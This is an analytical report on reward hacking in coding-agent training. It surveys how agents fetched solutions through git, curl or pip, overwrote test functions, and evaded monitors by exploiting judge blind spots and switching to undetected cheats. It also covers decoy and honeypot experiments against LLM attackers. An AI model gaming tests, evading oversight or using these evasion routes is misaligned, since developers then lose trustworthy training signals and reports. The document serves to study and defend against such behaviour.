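The model card *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the gains of Z.ai's next model over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base model, but gives no cheating rate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai studied the model's attempts at reward hacking and tried to prevent them, but it doesn't give a rate either. Much of the work it describes concerned the graders, the programs that score each attempt. Z.ai built them without access to the reference solution, and counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct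 solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Baseten, which offers the model to its customers, reports that Z.ai also used records of earlier attempts to close reward shortcuts. Better graders make wrong solutions less likely to pass, but don't prevent an agent from copying a correct solution.

The model card does show that Z.ai still restricted what GLM-5.3 could access when testing it after training. On NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build a whole software project from a description, the company used rules and a language model to block unauthorised downloads. On the security benchmark CyberGym, it removed all version history and allowed connections only to a short list of sites. These precautions are little evidence about GLM-5.3's honesty, because such restrictions are routine. Z.ai applied a similar list of allowed sites to two competitors' models on another security benchmark.

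### Open refusals

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba also had trouble with agents fetching solutions from GitHub, and it chose to tell them that this was forbidden. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team first removed the branches, tags and remotes (links to the online original) from each task's copy of the code. Later in reinforcement learning, agents began to restore the links with "git remote add", or to fetch the history again with "git clone" or curl. Cutting off the network was not practical, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation.

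The team therefore added a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a link to a code repository and a network keyword such as git, curl or wget. The agent gets a message naming the prohibited action and can continue working.

According to the technical report, an agent trained without this blocker learned to retrieve the real fix through various git commands as it became more capable, even though the team had already removed the remotes and the later commits. When the team trained with the blocker, the average rollout grew from 50 turns to 130, which the team interprets as an emerging ability to work on long tasks. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team concluded that the improved blocker had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking.

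This result is stronger than Z.ai's because it includes a comparison, but it still doesn't show what the agent learned. The team doesn't report a rate or the number of rollouts it inspected. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that has stopped attempting forbidden actions from one that keeps trying and being blocked, although only the first has learned avoidance. Longer rollouts are consistent with honest persistence, but repeated blocked attempts would also lengthen them.

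The rule also has at least one gap. An agent can use pip, the standard installer for Python packages, to install a newer release of the software it is supposed to repair, and then read the fix in the installed files. That command contains no repository link, so the rule as described would not block it. Agents have done this in other developers' training runs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on a system for training agents, lists it alongside searching the version history and downloading the original source.

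The Qwen team trained several specialised models, including the software engineering model that trained with the blocker. They then distilled these into the single model that people use, which means they trained it to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. Whatever the software engineering model learned about forbidden commands could have weakened or changed during distillation.

*IQuest-Q1* describes a similar system of refusals. Its developers based the blocking rules on hacks they had observed, and installed them as hooks, small programs that run before a tool call, in three commercial and open-source harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. After each rollout, further rules and a language model check the commands, outputs and submitted solution, and the developers use the results to tighten the blocking rules.

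Their description of these safeguards gives no cheating rate. It also does not make clear what happens to a rollout in which the agent tries to cheat, is refused and then fixes the bug honestly. The developers drop confirmed hacks from training, but this rollout might not count as one because it ends in a legitimate solution. If it stays in, the update reinforces the refused command along with the fix. *IQuest-Q1* mentions penalties for reward hacking, which would counteract that reinforcement if they also apply to failed attempts.

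### A penalty after the rollout

For another model, Qwen-Turbo, the Qwen team let agents cheat and deducted reward afterwards. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents still searched the version history in 21% of rollouts, although cleaning had removed the benefit of doing so. The team was more worried about agents that looked for the solution outside the environment, where cleaning can't remove it.

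Its behaviour monitor records the commands, network connections, opened files and edits in each rollout, and compares them with a list of high-risk patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. A match penalises individual tokens, whereas Xiaomi's method for MiMo-V2.6 cancels the reward of the whole rollout. An AI reviewer regularly reads a sample of recent rollouts, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. When the reviewer finds a new shortcut that recurs, the team adds it to the list.

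The team then used three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used set of repair tasks from real software projects, to compare Qwen-Turbo trained with the monitor and without it. The total pass rate includes both flagged and unflagged passes.

| Benchmark | Rollouts that triggered the monitor | All passes | Passes without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.5% → 2.1% | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% |
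| SWE-bench Multilingual | 31.2% → 1.6% | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30.6% → 0.2% | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% |
| Average | 37.8% → 1.3% | 68.8% → 61.1% | 40.2% → 60.5% |

These are the most informative figures these developers have published, because they count attempts to cheat in a setting where cheating works. About three quarters of the flagged rollouts from the unmonitored model passed the tests. The monitored model had the same opportunity but rarely cheated in any way the monitor could detect, which nearly meets the definition of avoidance. Developers who use a system that blocks or fakes the result can't get this kind of evidence until they switch it off and watch what the agent does.

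The same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so an agent that had switched to a shortcut missing from the list would count as clean. The total pass rate is a rough check on this. If the agent had replaced its old shortcuts with equally good ones that the monitor missed, its pass rate should have stayed at about 69%, but it fell to 61%. So the agent probably gave up much of what it had gained by cheating, though undetected cheating could still account for some of the 61%.

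The monitored model's honest work wasn't obviously better either. Among rollouts without a flag, 65% passed for the unmonitored model and 61% for the monitored one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the monitored model, which probably worked honestly on hard tasks where the unmonitored model would have cheated. The monitored model had more clean passes mainly because it attempted many more tasks honestly.

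In the unmonitored run, clean performance dropped sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high, so a developer who watched only the test results could have missed the problem.

### Closing the leaks before training

Xiaomi put much of its effort into preparing environments so that cheating would not work. *MiMo-V2.6* describes repair tasks in which early versions of its models looked for published fixes. One agent had to repair a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It reasoned that a more recent fix might exist, so it installed a newer release and read the source code. Others downloaded a single corrected file, copied the whole updated project or read the online discussion of the bug.

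Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples for a stage before reinforcement learning. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but doesn't quantify the improvement. Unlike a fake result or a missing file, these examples explicitly identify what was wrong with the action.

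Xiaomi also isolated the environments from the network and told agents not to retrieve existing solutions. Its hack agent searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits, starting from the known cases, and found many that the developers had never seen in training.

During the final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts for both of Xiaomi's models. In a batch of 25,000 rollouts, 2% would be 500, although these earned no reward. The figure covers only hacks that Xiaomi's checks detected, and it reflects the combined effects of the training examples, the instructions, the cleaning and the cancelled rewards. This makes it hard to tell how much the hack agent contributed, or whether the models would leave a published fix alone if they could reach one.

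Other developers close leaks with simpler methods. *Agent Lightning v1.0* disables Git commands and hides the folder that holds the version history. This is hard to get around, but it also removes a legitimate debugging tool. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across many kinds of task, models copied working code from version history, build folders and a second source directory. The developers deleted the code from these places and protected the test files from editing. They had seen the same behaviour in both training and benchmark evaluations.

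Even if every leak were closed, models could still game the tests without copying an answer. Xiaomi compared training with and without a grader that examined the quality of each solution. Without the grader, models under pressure to pass more tests increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. An interceptor that checks for forbidden reads would miss all of this, because the agent is only editing code it has permission to edit.

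### Why new routes appear

The clearest case of rerouting is Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose agents reconnected to GitHub after the developers removed the history they could have read locally. Training may have taught them to do this because the local route no longer earned reward. But a more capable agent might have found the online route even if the local one had stayed open. GLM-5.2 had a higher rate of potential hacking than GLM-5.1, which fits this second explanation. Xiaomi's hack agent also fits it, because it found many routes before any model in training had been seen using them.

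A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by training two copies of the same model, one with the local history intact and one without it, and counting how often each goes online for the fix. If removing local access to the fix causes the model to look online instead, the copy without the history should go online much more often.

The answer matters more for predicting what fake observations would do than for a developer who only wants to stop cheating, since both explanations call for a growing list of rules. In these reports, agents tried new routes after finding that something was missing, and a refusal may prompt an agent to rephrase its command. A convincing fake could end the search, because an agent that thinks it has the answer has no reason to try another path in that rollout. The agent would then stumble on fewer new routes, but any it found that the developer had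 missed would still earn reward.

### False positives

An interceptor also flags some legitimate commands by mistake, and returning a fake result makes those mistakes more harmful. The *GLM-5.3* model card gives two examples of mistaken checks from benchmark evaluations. PostTrainBench, in which agents train language models, forbids the use of outside companies' models. Its original check searched the code for telltale patterns and flagged agents that were using OpenAI's software library, which also works with local models, to run a model on their own machine. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, a check for forbidden imports was so broad that it could reject valid solutions. Z.ai replaced both checks with inspection by a language model.

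The card doesn't report how many honest solutions the old checks rejected, and neither check returned fake results. But both failed by treating a superficial feature of the code as evidence of intent, and a rule-based interceptor is likely to fail in the same way. Intercepting is also harder because Z.ai's inspectors could examine a finished solution, whereas an interceptor has to decide in the middle of a rollout, before the agent has used whatever it was looking for.

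A second-stage judge reduces these errors, but may not reduce them enough. The broad rules in *FrogNano* flagged 546 rollouts, of which 515 were honest. A judge that confirmed every real hack and wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest rollouts would send fake observations to 31 cheating agents and 26 honest ones. If successful training reduced the real hacks to 3 and honest work was still flagged as often as before, about 90% of the fake observations would go to honest agents.

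An honest agent might search the version history to see when a function last changed. If the interceptor mistakes this for a search for the fix and returns an empty history, the agent concludes that the function has never changed, looks for the bug somewhere else and fails the tests. The training update then makes the agent less likely to search the history. If the false output lowers the agent's chance of passing from 40% to 20%, the average pressure against the search is 0.20. If a refusal takes only a little time and lowers the chance to 38%, the pressure is 0.02, so the fake result discourages the search about ten times as strongly as the refusal does.

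*IQuest-Q1* describes a practice that could limit the damage from false alarms. Before each update, its developers determine what caused a failure and exclude faults in the environment or the harness from the learning signal. A developer who uses fake observations could similarly have a stronger model reread every rollout that received one and exclude those in which the flagged command was legitimate. This would keep training from wrongly discouraging legitimate commands, although the agent would still have spent the rest of the rollout working from false information.

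## Experiments in which attackers meet decoys in a network

AI developers rarely report how often an agent believes fake results, or what it does once it stops believing them. Security researchers have measured both in attackers. They put decoys in a test network, let a program, a language model or a person attack it, and record where the attacker spends its time. A few of the programs are trained by reinforcement learning, as coding agents are. But nearly all of these attackers can succeed only by attacking, whereas a coding agent can also do its task honestly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how agents learn to recognise and ignore fakes than of whether they would stop cheating.

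### Attackers that learn from reward

The experiment most like a coding agent's training uses the same algorithm, GRPO. In *TRIDENT*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to plan attacks in CyberWheel, a simulator of company networks. The simulated network has 15 machines, and a defender program protects them with decoys. The defender had learned its tactics earlier and stayed fixed during the experiment. The trained model, called the planner, reads a summary of past attacks and writes a strategy. A second model turns the strategy into a short program that picks which machine to attack next, and the simulator runs this program against the defender.

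The planner's reward comes from the log of that run. The planner gains 0.2 for each machine it disrupts and less for the steps leading up to a disruption. It loses 0.1 for a failed action and 0.5 for touching a decoy. It also loses 10 each time it tries to read the simulator's hidden labels, which show which machines are decoys, so it has to judge each machine by how it responds.

Masukawa and colleagues also trained the planner without the decoy penalty. By default, CyberWheel counts an attack on a decoy as a success for the attacker and rewards the defender for the diversion. The planner learned to attack decoys repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose. With the penalty, the planner's reward rose while the defender's fell.

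If an agent in a coding environment could pass by copying the invented test outputs, the environment would have the same fault as the unpenalised run. Grading with the genuine tests avoids this but adds no penalty, so a fake observation falls between a decoy that earns reward and one that carries a penalty of 0.5. A third run with decoys worth exactly zero would have been a closer comparison.

In the paper's example of code produced by the trained planner, the program counts failures on each machine and moves on to another target after three. The planner's written strategy listed detecting and avoiding decoys among its aims, but this rule would also abandon a genuine machine that was hard to break into. The rule requires only a count of failures, not a way to recognize decoys. A coding agent that followed the same rule would drop an answer file that kept failing and look for another, which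 would be discounting followed by a search for something better, rather than avoidance.

The researchers then tested several attackers over 188 episodes of 100 steps, in three runs each.

| Attacker | Defender's average reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4,575 |
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter planner | 2,108 |
| GPT-4o as planner, untrained for this task | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter planner, prompted to reason step by step | 1,729 |
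| Trained 7-billion-parameter planner | 36 |
| Conventional reinforcement learning, without a language model | −66 |

The defender's reward in CyberWheel reflects how well its decoys work, so the fall from 4,575 to 36 would be expected if the attacker had stopped falling for them. An attacker that did nothing would also keep this reward low. But the planner tended to earn more in episodes where the defender earned less (a rank correlation of −0.73), so the planner was evidently making progress elsewhere.

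Masukawa and colleagues do not attribute the fall in the defender's reward to decoy avoidance alone. Untrained planners had already more than halved it, perhaps because the defender had learned to expect the fixed rules. The conventional attacker, which chose one action at a time and wrote no code, reduced it even further. Training against this defender helped the attackers, but it's unclear from the scores how much of the benefit came from recognising decoys.

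An earlier experiment suggests that a penalty does not always teach avoidance. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, added fake machines and fake passwords to CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for training automated attackers. Their decoys look like real machines but reject every connection. Their honeypots let the attacker in, but contain only passwords that open nothing and links to dummy machines. The attacker loses 100 points for the first contact with a decoy or honeypot and 10 for trying a fake password. It gains 1,000 for taking over a real machine and 5,000 for winning the game.

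Two of the attackers used forms of Q-learning. A third tried every unused password it held, and a fourth acted at random. The table shows how often each attacker took over all nine real machines in runs with different numbers of fakes near its starting point.

| Attacker | Wins among decoys | Wins among honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 65% | 27% |
| Deep Q-learning | 59% | 19% |
| Random actions | 59% | 19% |
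| Trying every password | 0% | 0% |

Deep Q-learning did no better than acting at random, and tabular Q-learning did only a little better. If the learners picked up any skill at avoiding decoys, it hardly affected their success. One likely reason is that the penalty for attacking a decoy was small compared with the reward for attacking a real machine. With one decoy for every real machine, an attacker that can't tell them apart and tries both gains 1,000 half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average gain of 450 per attempt. For the planner in CyberWheel, the penalty for touching a decoy was two and a half times the reward for disrupting a machine. The learners' training was also short, at 250 rounds of up to 5,000 steps.

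Honeypots hindered the attackers more than decoys did. Walter and colleagues explain that each fake password inside a honeypot gives the attacker more to try, so the attacker stays longer. The share of wasted actions rose with the number of fakes, and fakes near the starting point hindered attackers more than those near the goal. Fake passwords are the closest counterpart to an invented test file, but they appeared only inside honeypots, so their effect can't be separated from that of the fake machine.

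If coding agents respond in the same way, they would spend more of the rollout running and debugging against an invented test suite than they would on an empty file. They would then be less likely to finish an honest repair, so training would discourage the forbidden command more strongly.

### Language models as attackers

Most experiments with language-model attackers use finished models and don't train them on the outcome. They therefore show how readily a model treats decoys as real before such training, but not what it would learn from them. In the worked example, that initial tendency helps determine whether training leads to avoidance or discounting.

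The first decoys aimed at language models, in late 2024, relied on prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the attacker will read. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Decoys that contain no instructions are closer to what an interceptor returns, and they have often worked well. *Perry* (2025), a framework for testing deception, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet against three arrangements of decoys. The model stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of the 10 trials with each arrangement. Two thefts are too few to prove that the decoys prevented any, but the model also spent about 90% of its commands on decoys when they were present.

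*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared a fake result with a plain denial. A small language model had 60 sessions to steal records from a web service with a debugging page. The page leaked a working key in 20 sessions, returned "not found" in another 20, and supplied a fake key in the rest. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the working key and in none of the others. In 19 of the 20 fake-key sessions, it tried the key, which triggered an alarm and cut off its access.

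Ghifiardi concludes that removing the leak alone prevented the thefts and that the fake key only added detection. This result was almost guaranteed, since the page gave out the real key in only one of the three conditions. The study counted thefts but not further attempts, so it doesn't show whether the fake key or the denial would have done more to stop the model from trying again.

In a separate exercise, Ghifiardi let groups of agents attack the service together. Three of them used the fake key and lost access, then sent 58 more requests, some with the same fake key minutes later. The service refused them all. An open refusal evidently doesn't make an untrained model stop when it has nothing else to do.

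Decoys also did little when the attacker could still reach a real weakness. In two exploratory sessions, a larger model ignored every decoy that Ghifiardi had placed around the service, found a genuine key on another page and exported the records in six requests. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limitation in AgentTrap, which reduced the attack success rate only from 96% to 79% when it put fake pages beside the vulnerable one. An interceptor with low recall has the same limitation because it lets many forbidden actions through.

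Roh and colleagues tried to close that gap with a two-stage defence. It first observes any visitor whose traffic looks suspicious. If the visitor then touches a planted fake, or sends an attack to a page that the defender expected to be vulnerable, a router silently diverts all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. The attacker can break into the copy without doing any harm.

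Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 vulnerable web applications without this defence and 5 with it. The researchers also ran ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX compromised 20 of the 40 without the defence and none with it, although 9 of the 40 defended tasks produced no valid run. ARTEX's total fell from 15 to 0 on 20 further applications that were not used in the design.

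ARTEX kept attacking and broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20, so the defence mostly moved its successful attacks to a harmless place. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that returned an error instead, and they say their results do not establish an advantage over blocking. For a coding agent, the equivalent result would be a sharp fall in successful cheating with little change in attempted cheating.

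The instructions for both attackers advised scepticism about conveniently placed shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, but ARTEX reported one as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30, ARTEX had no working attack, so the false finding came from the bait alone. In another 7 runs, it recorded a planted secret but questioned it. The attackers used different models, tools and instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

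ARTEX's doubts usually came from checking whether a response made sense. In one run, it found that a page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed. The same check could expose an interceptor that answers every forbidden command with the same dummy text. To pass such a check, invented test cases would have to agree with the problem statement, the rest of the code and each other.

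Noticing a fake did not always change what the attacker did. In 10 runs, ARTEX reported at least one item as a decoy or trap, but in 5 of these it still reported another planted secret as genuine. Roh and colleagues compare this with questionnaire research by Prinos and colleagues, who found that models keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. Reinforcement learning would probably make this less common, since a model that recognised fakes but used them anyway would fail more often than one that avoided them.

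A change of prompt alone can make models much better at recognising decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) asked three open-weight models to judge whether services on a network were real. They tested each model with a plain prompt and with one that explained how to interpret known signs of a honeypot. The tools were the same in both conditions and found telltale signs in almost every case. The models identified 19% of honeypots with the plain prompt and 97% with the explanation. The explanation also reduced how often they mistook the one real service in the test for a honeypot, from 4.9% of cases to 0.7%.

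The models had already seen the evidence but had not drawn the conclusion from it. They were prompted rather than trained, and nobody has shown that reward alone would teach the same lesson as quickly. But the result suggests that an agent could recognize an interceptor's fakes without any new ability, if it learned to connect signs it can already observe with the failure that follows.

In the worked example, such a change would turn training from discouraging cheating to encouraging it. At 80% recall, an agent that recognises 19% of fakes passes 28% of the time when it tries to cheat, well below the 40% pass rate for honest work. If it recognises 97% of fakes, its pass rate when it tries to cheat rises to 49%.

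Attackers that recognise decoys tend to redirect their effort. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave an attacker based on OpenAI's o3-mini tools for detecting honeypots. After breaking into one, it gave up much sooner and wasted 92% less money on it. With a budget of $5, it confirmed break-ins on an average of 3.7 real machines, against 2.3 when it chose targets at random. The tools identified the honeypots, and the most accurate one relied on a difference between honeypots and real machines that the researchers had built into their laboratory, so the savings are probably larger than an attacker would achieve elsewhere.

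Some models backed away from attacks they had planned. Cordeiro and colleagues asked each model for its next step, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. Across real and fake services, models given the plain prompt then decided to avoid the target in 23% of the attacks they had planned, and models given the explanation did so in 40%. These were answers to a questionnaire, and a model that avoids one target on a network can still attack the others.

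### Human attackers

The best evidence on how a warning about deception affects people comes from the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional security testers attacked a simulated network in a two-day exercise. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the design. Each participant worked on a copy of the same network, and the copies differed only in whether they had decoys. One group faced decoys without knowing it, a second was told there might be deception although there was none, a third had both the decoys and the warning, and a control group had neither. The researchers recorded progress towards real targets and collected questionnaires and cognitive data.

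Walter and colleagues, including the study's lead researcher, report that decoys impeded and delayed participants whether or not they knew about the deception. Cordeiro and colleagues add that warning participants about deception was enough to make them progress less and work harder, even when they could not reliably identify the decoys. According to the 2021 survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, participants who knew about the deception also took much longer to act. Those who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt, and to become frustrated.

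The warning made participants slower and more hesitant in general. They weren't specifically avoiding decoys, which would have required them to tell decoys from real machines. Where there were no decoys, the extra caution can only have been towards real systems. *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire for measuring how tempting decoys are, similarly concludes from this research that deception works even if attackers merely believe it may be in use.

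The closest equivalent for a coding agent would be an instruction that some command outputs may be false. An agent that reacted as the testers did would spend longer checking all its results, including the genuine output of its own tests. That might make cheating less attractive, but it would also slow down honest work.

Human attackers also meet fakes much less often than an agent in training would. Walter and colleagues point out that most things on a computer network are real, so attackers tend to assume that decoys are real too, even when there is evidence that they aren't. If an interceptor catches 80% of an agent's attempts, most of the answer files the agent opens are fake. Assuming that things are real works well for an attacker on ordinary networks, but an agent that did the same would repeatedly lose its reward.

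### The missing honest alternative

The attackers in these experiments had to break into something, so they could not complete their task legitimately, as a developer hopes a coding agent will. They were in the same position as a coding agent with an unsolvable task. If there is no penalty, attempts are worthwhile for such an agent at any recall below 100%.

Theory predicts that an agent with no alternative will persist, as these attackers did, but it predicts something different when honest work often succeeds. Their persistence is therefore no evidence that a coding agent would also persist. The attackers most resemble a coding agent on tasks it has little chance of solving, which are also the tasks on which Gui found most attempts to cheat. Their behaviour may thus be a fair guide only to the hardest part of a training run.

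Findings about recognition depend less on the attacker's goal. A fake has the same flaws whether or not the agent could have worked honestly, and noticing them helps an attacker move to a real target or a coding agent return to the repair in time to pass. The sharp improvement in Cordeiro's experiment and ARTEX's consistency checks should therefore carry over, at least as evidence of what models can learn.

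The CyberWheel planner's behaviour is only partly informative about training with fake observations. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that drops unproductive targets, but the planner was trained with a penalty that fake observations lack, and it had no legitimate task to do instead of attacking. Researchers could add a legitimate maintenance job with a modest reward to the simulator, then vary the share of decoys and count how often the planner still chose to attack.

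One experiment with untrained models, *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026), left the intended solution working. It added fake strings, false hints and pages that lead nowhere to 11 web-security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string. Agents that still found the right string typically needed about 20 more turns. The effect varied widely by model and puzzle. Some combinations hardly changed, while in others a model that had solved the puzzle before never solved it with the traps added. Some of the traps contained instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of false evidence.

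Twenty turns is a substantial delay, so the worked example may have underestimated how much a fake sets an agent back. It assumed that an agent that recognises a fake and returns to honest work has a 38% chance of passing, down from 40%. If rollouts have a strict turn limit and the chance falls to 30%, attempts stop being worthwhile at 85% recall instead of 96%. Time-consuming fakes could therefore deter an agent even if it never believes them for long.

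Ghifiardi's group exercises included an agent with a legitimate reason to use the service. In one exercise, this agent had a valid key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, chose the key that seemed to have leaked there over its own, and lost its access. In another, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Neither agent was learning from the outcome, so these cases show only that a model may take a forbidden shortcut even when it already has what it needs.

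## Experiments on language models trained against detected cheating

The most direct way to test what fake observations teach would be to train matched copies of one language model with fakes, with explicit blocks and with neither, then compare how often they cheat. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have instead trained models against monitors that detect cheating and then deduct reward or discard the rollout. These models see no false information, but the effect on reward can be similar to that of a fake. The researchers also compared several versions of the same training run, which AI developers rarely do.

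### Penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could pass without solving. The prompt included the name of the function that would check the solution, run_tests(). If the model defined a function with that name in its answer, its version replaced the real one, and the answer only had to pass the model's own tests. In preliminary runs, the untrained model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. The model learned to cheat this way after 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it cheated in 79% of its answers to new problems. Those problems used other names for the function, so the model had learned more than just to define run_tests().

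An answer that passed the tests earned 3.5, including 0.5 for compiling. The standard penalty was 3, so a detected cheat earned 0.5, the same as code that compiled but failed the tests. The penalty is therefore a fair stand-in for a fake observation that the agent believes, since both turn a successful cheat into an ordinary failure. The model wrote each answer in one go, so the experiment has no counterpart to an agent that recognises the fake and returns to honest work.

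The preliminary runs compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged rollouts from training. With a monitor that used the true labels, penalties kept cheating near zero and screening left it at 0.9%. This monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so it did not flag answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Overwriting hardly increased under penalties but grew under screening, even though training never reinforced an answer that needed it.

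The growth under screening supports the prediction that an honest success can reinforce a forbidden action that contributed nothing to it. Screening made the problem worse by removing the failures. Most of the remaining overwriting answers were correct, which made overwriting look more useful than it was. A developer using fake observations could make the same mistake by dropping every rollout in which the agent acted on a fake. Most of the remaining attempts to cheat would be ones that the interceptor missed or that ended in an honest repair, and training would reinforce them.

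### Monitors with learnable mistakes

Wong and colleagues' main experiments used ten runs per condition and two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. Most runs still ended in cheating when a standard penalty was attached to either monitor.

They also simulated less accurate monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. These did at least as well as the realistic monitors, even when the realistic ones had been more accurate before training. The table shows the model's expected reward from cheating and from honest work that solves 35% of problems. The first row is Wong and colleagues' own calculation, and the other two extend it to the 70% monitor and the judge.

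| Monitor | Share of cheats caught before training | Cheating earns | Honest work earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

At the judge's initial recall, cheating already earned slightly more than honest work, and any loss of recall would have widened the gap. The 70% monitor did no worse than the judge, even though it penalised so many honest answers that it should have done much worse. This was probably because the model could learn what fooled the judge but could not learn to cause the monitor's mistakes, which followed no pattern.

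Some of what the model learned was simple. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so they explain only part of the evasion. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A developer who checks an interceptor's decisions with a second language model therefore can't assume their mistakes will be independent.

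The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first used forms of cheating that the probe already misclassified. Once cheating was common, the model's internal activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score for the same text. An interceptor that reads only commands can be evaded in the first way but not the second.

A penalty based on a probe stopped cheating in all three preliminary runs. The later runs had worse results, but they were also twice as long and used a probe trained on less closely related data. Either change could explain the difference. Three short runs with no cheating would be weak evidence that an interceptor works.

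Penalties of half the standard size did not stop the cheating. When the penalty was double the standard size and proportional to the monitor's score, the model degenerated in 40% of runs and gave almost only wrong answers. A fake observation adds no separate penalty, so it is unlikely to cause this kind of collapse.

Every unmonitored run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. This fits the theoretical prediction that an agent gains less from attempting to cheat when it has a good chance of succeeding honestly.

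Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks, answering medical questions and writing biographies. They used more sensitive monitors, easier problems and a stronger judge, and screened answers flagged by a probe rather than penalising them. The abstract of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that cheating fell from 70–100% to zero. The November version instead reports that some of the interventions returned cheating to its level before training, and that none eliminated it without reducing performance somewhat. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced cheating by 86 percentage points and the improved probe by only 9.

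### When the monitor misses a whole kind of cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of rerouting. They trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes both a solution and the function that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that the solution uses each number once, or by changing the puzzle to an easier one. Ward and colleagues deliberately used a monitor that caught every always-passing test but none of the other cheats.

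The model learned to write always-passing tests for most puzzles when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty eliminated these tests, but the model removed the check on about 26% of puzzles, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen a cheating rate of zero. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference to these results.

In a simpler experiment, a very small model answered questions about the colours of objects and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught every such word except "indeed", and the penalised model came to use "indeed" consistently.

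The model seems to have switched to a cheat that the monitor couldn't detect because the penalty stopped the detected cheat from earning reward. The evidence comes from Ward and colleagues' own training method, which leaves the reward unchanged and adds two sets of parameters to the model. Flagged rollouts update only one of the sets, which the researchers delete after training. During training with this method, the model still wrote always-passing tests, on up to 38% of puzzles, but the cheats that the monitor couldn't detect did not spread. After the deletion, the model almost never cheated in any way. Developers' reports don't settle whether penalties cause the same switch in coding agents.

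A fake observation also stops the detected cheat from earning reward, so it should create the same pressure to switch to the other kind of cheating. Two features of the experiment made switching easy, though. Earlier fine-tuning had left the model with a slight habit of each kind of cheating, so it didn't have to discover the other one. The model also wrote only one answer to each puzzle, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that believed a fake observation would stop searching for other routes.

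Penalties can work better when the monitor has no such gap. Ward and colleagues took their puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), which trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a penalty for detected cheating. As the penalty increased, cheating also fell on programming tests outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another, so the model had learned more than to avoid one trick in one puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues also removed all examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that an interceptor's success depends partly on how much the model cheats when training starts.

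An experiment on lying shows how misleading an average recall can be. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, used a lie detector to score emails written by an AI assistant. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful email 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught a random share q of lies, lying would score on average

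2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

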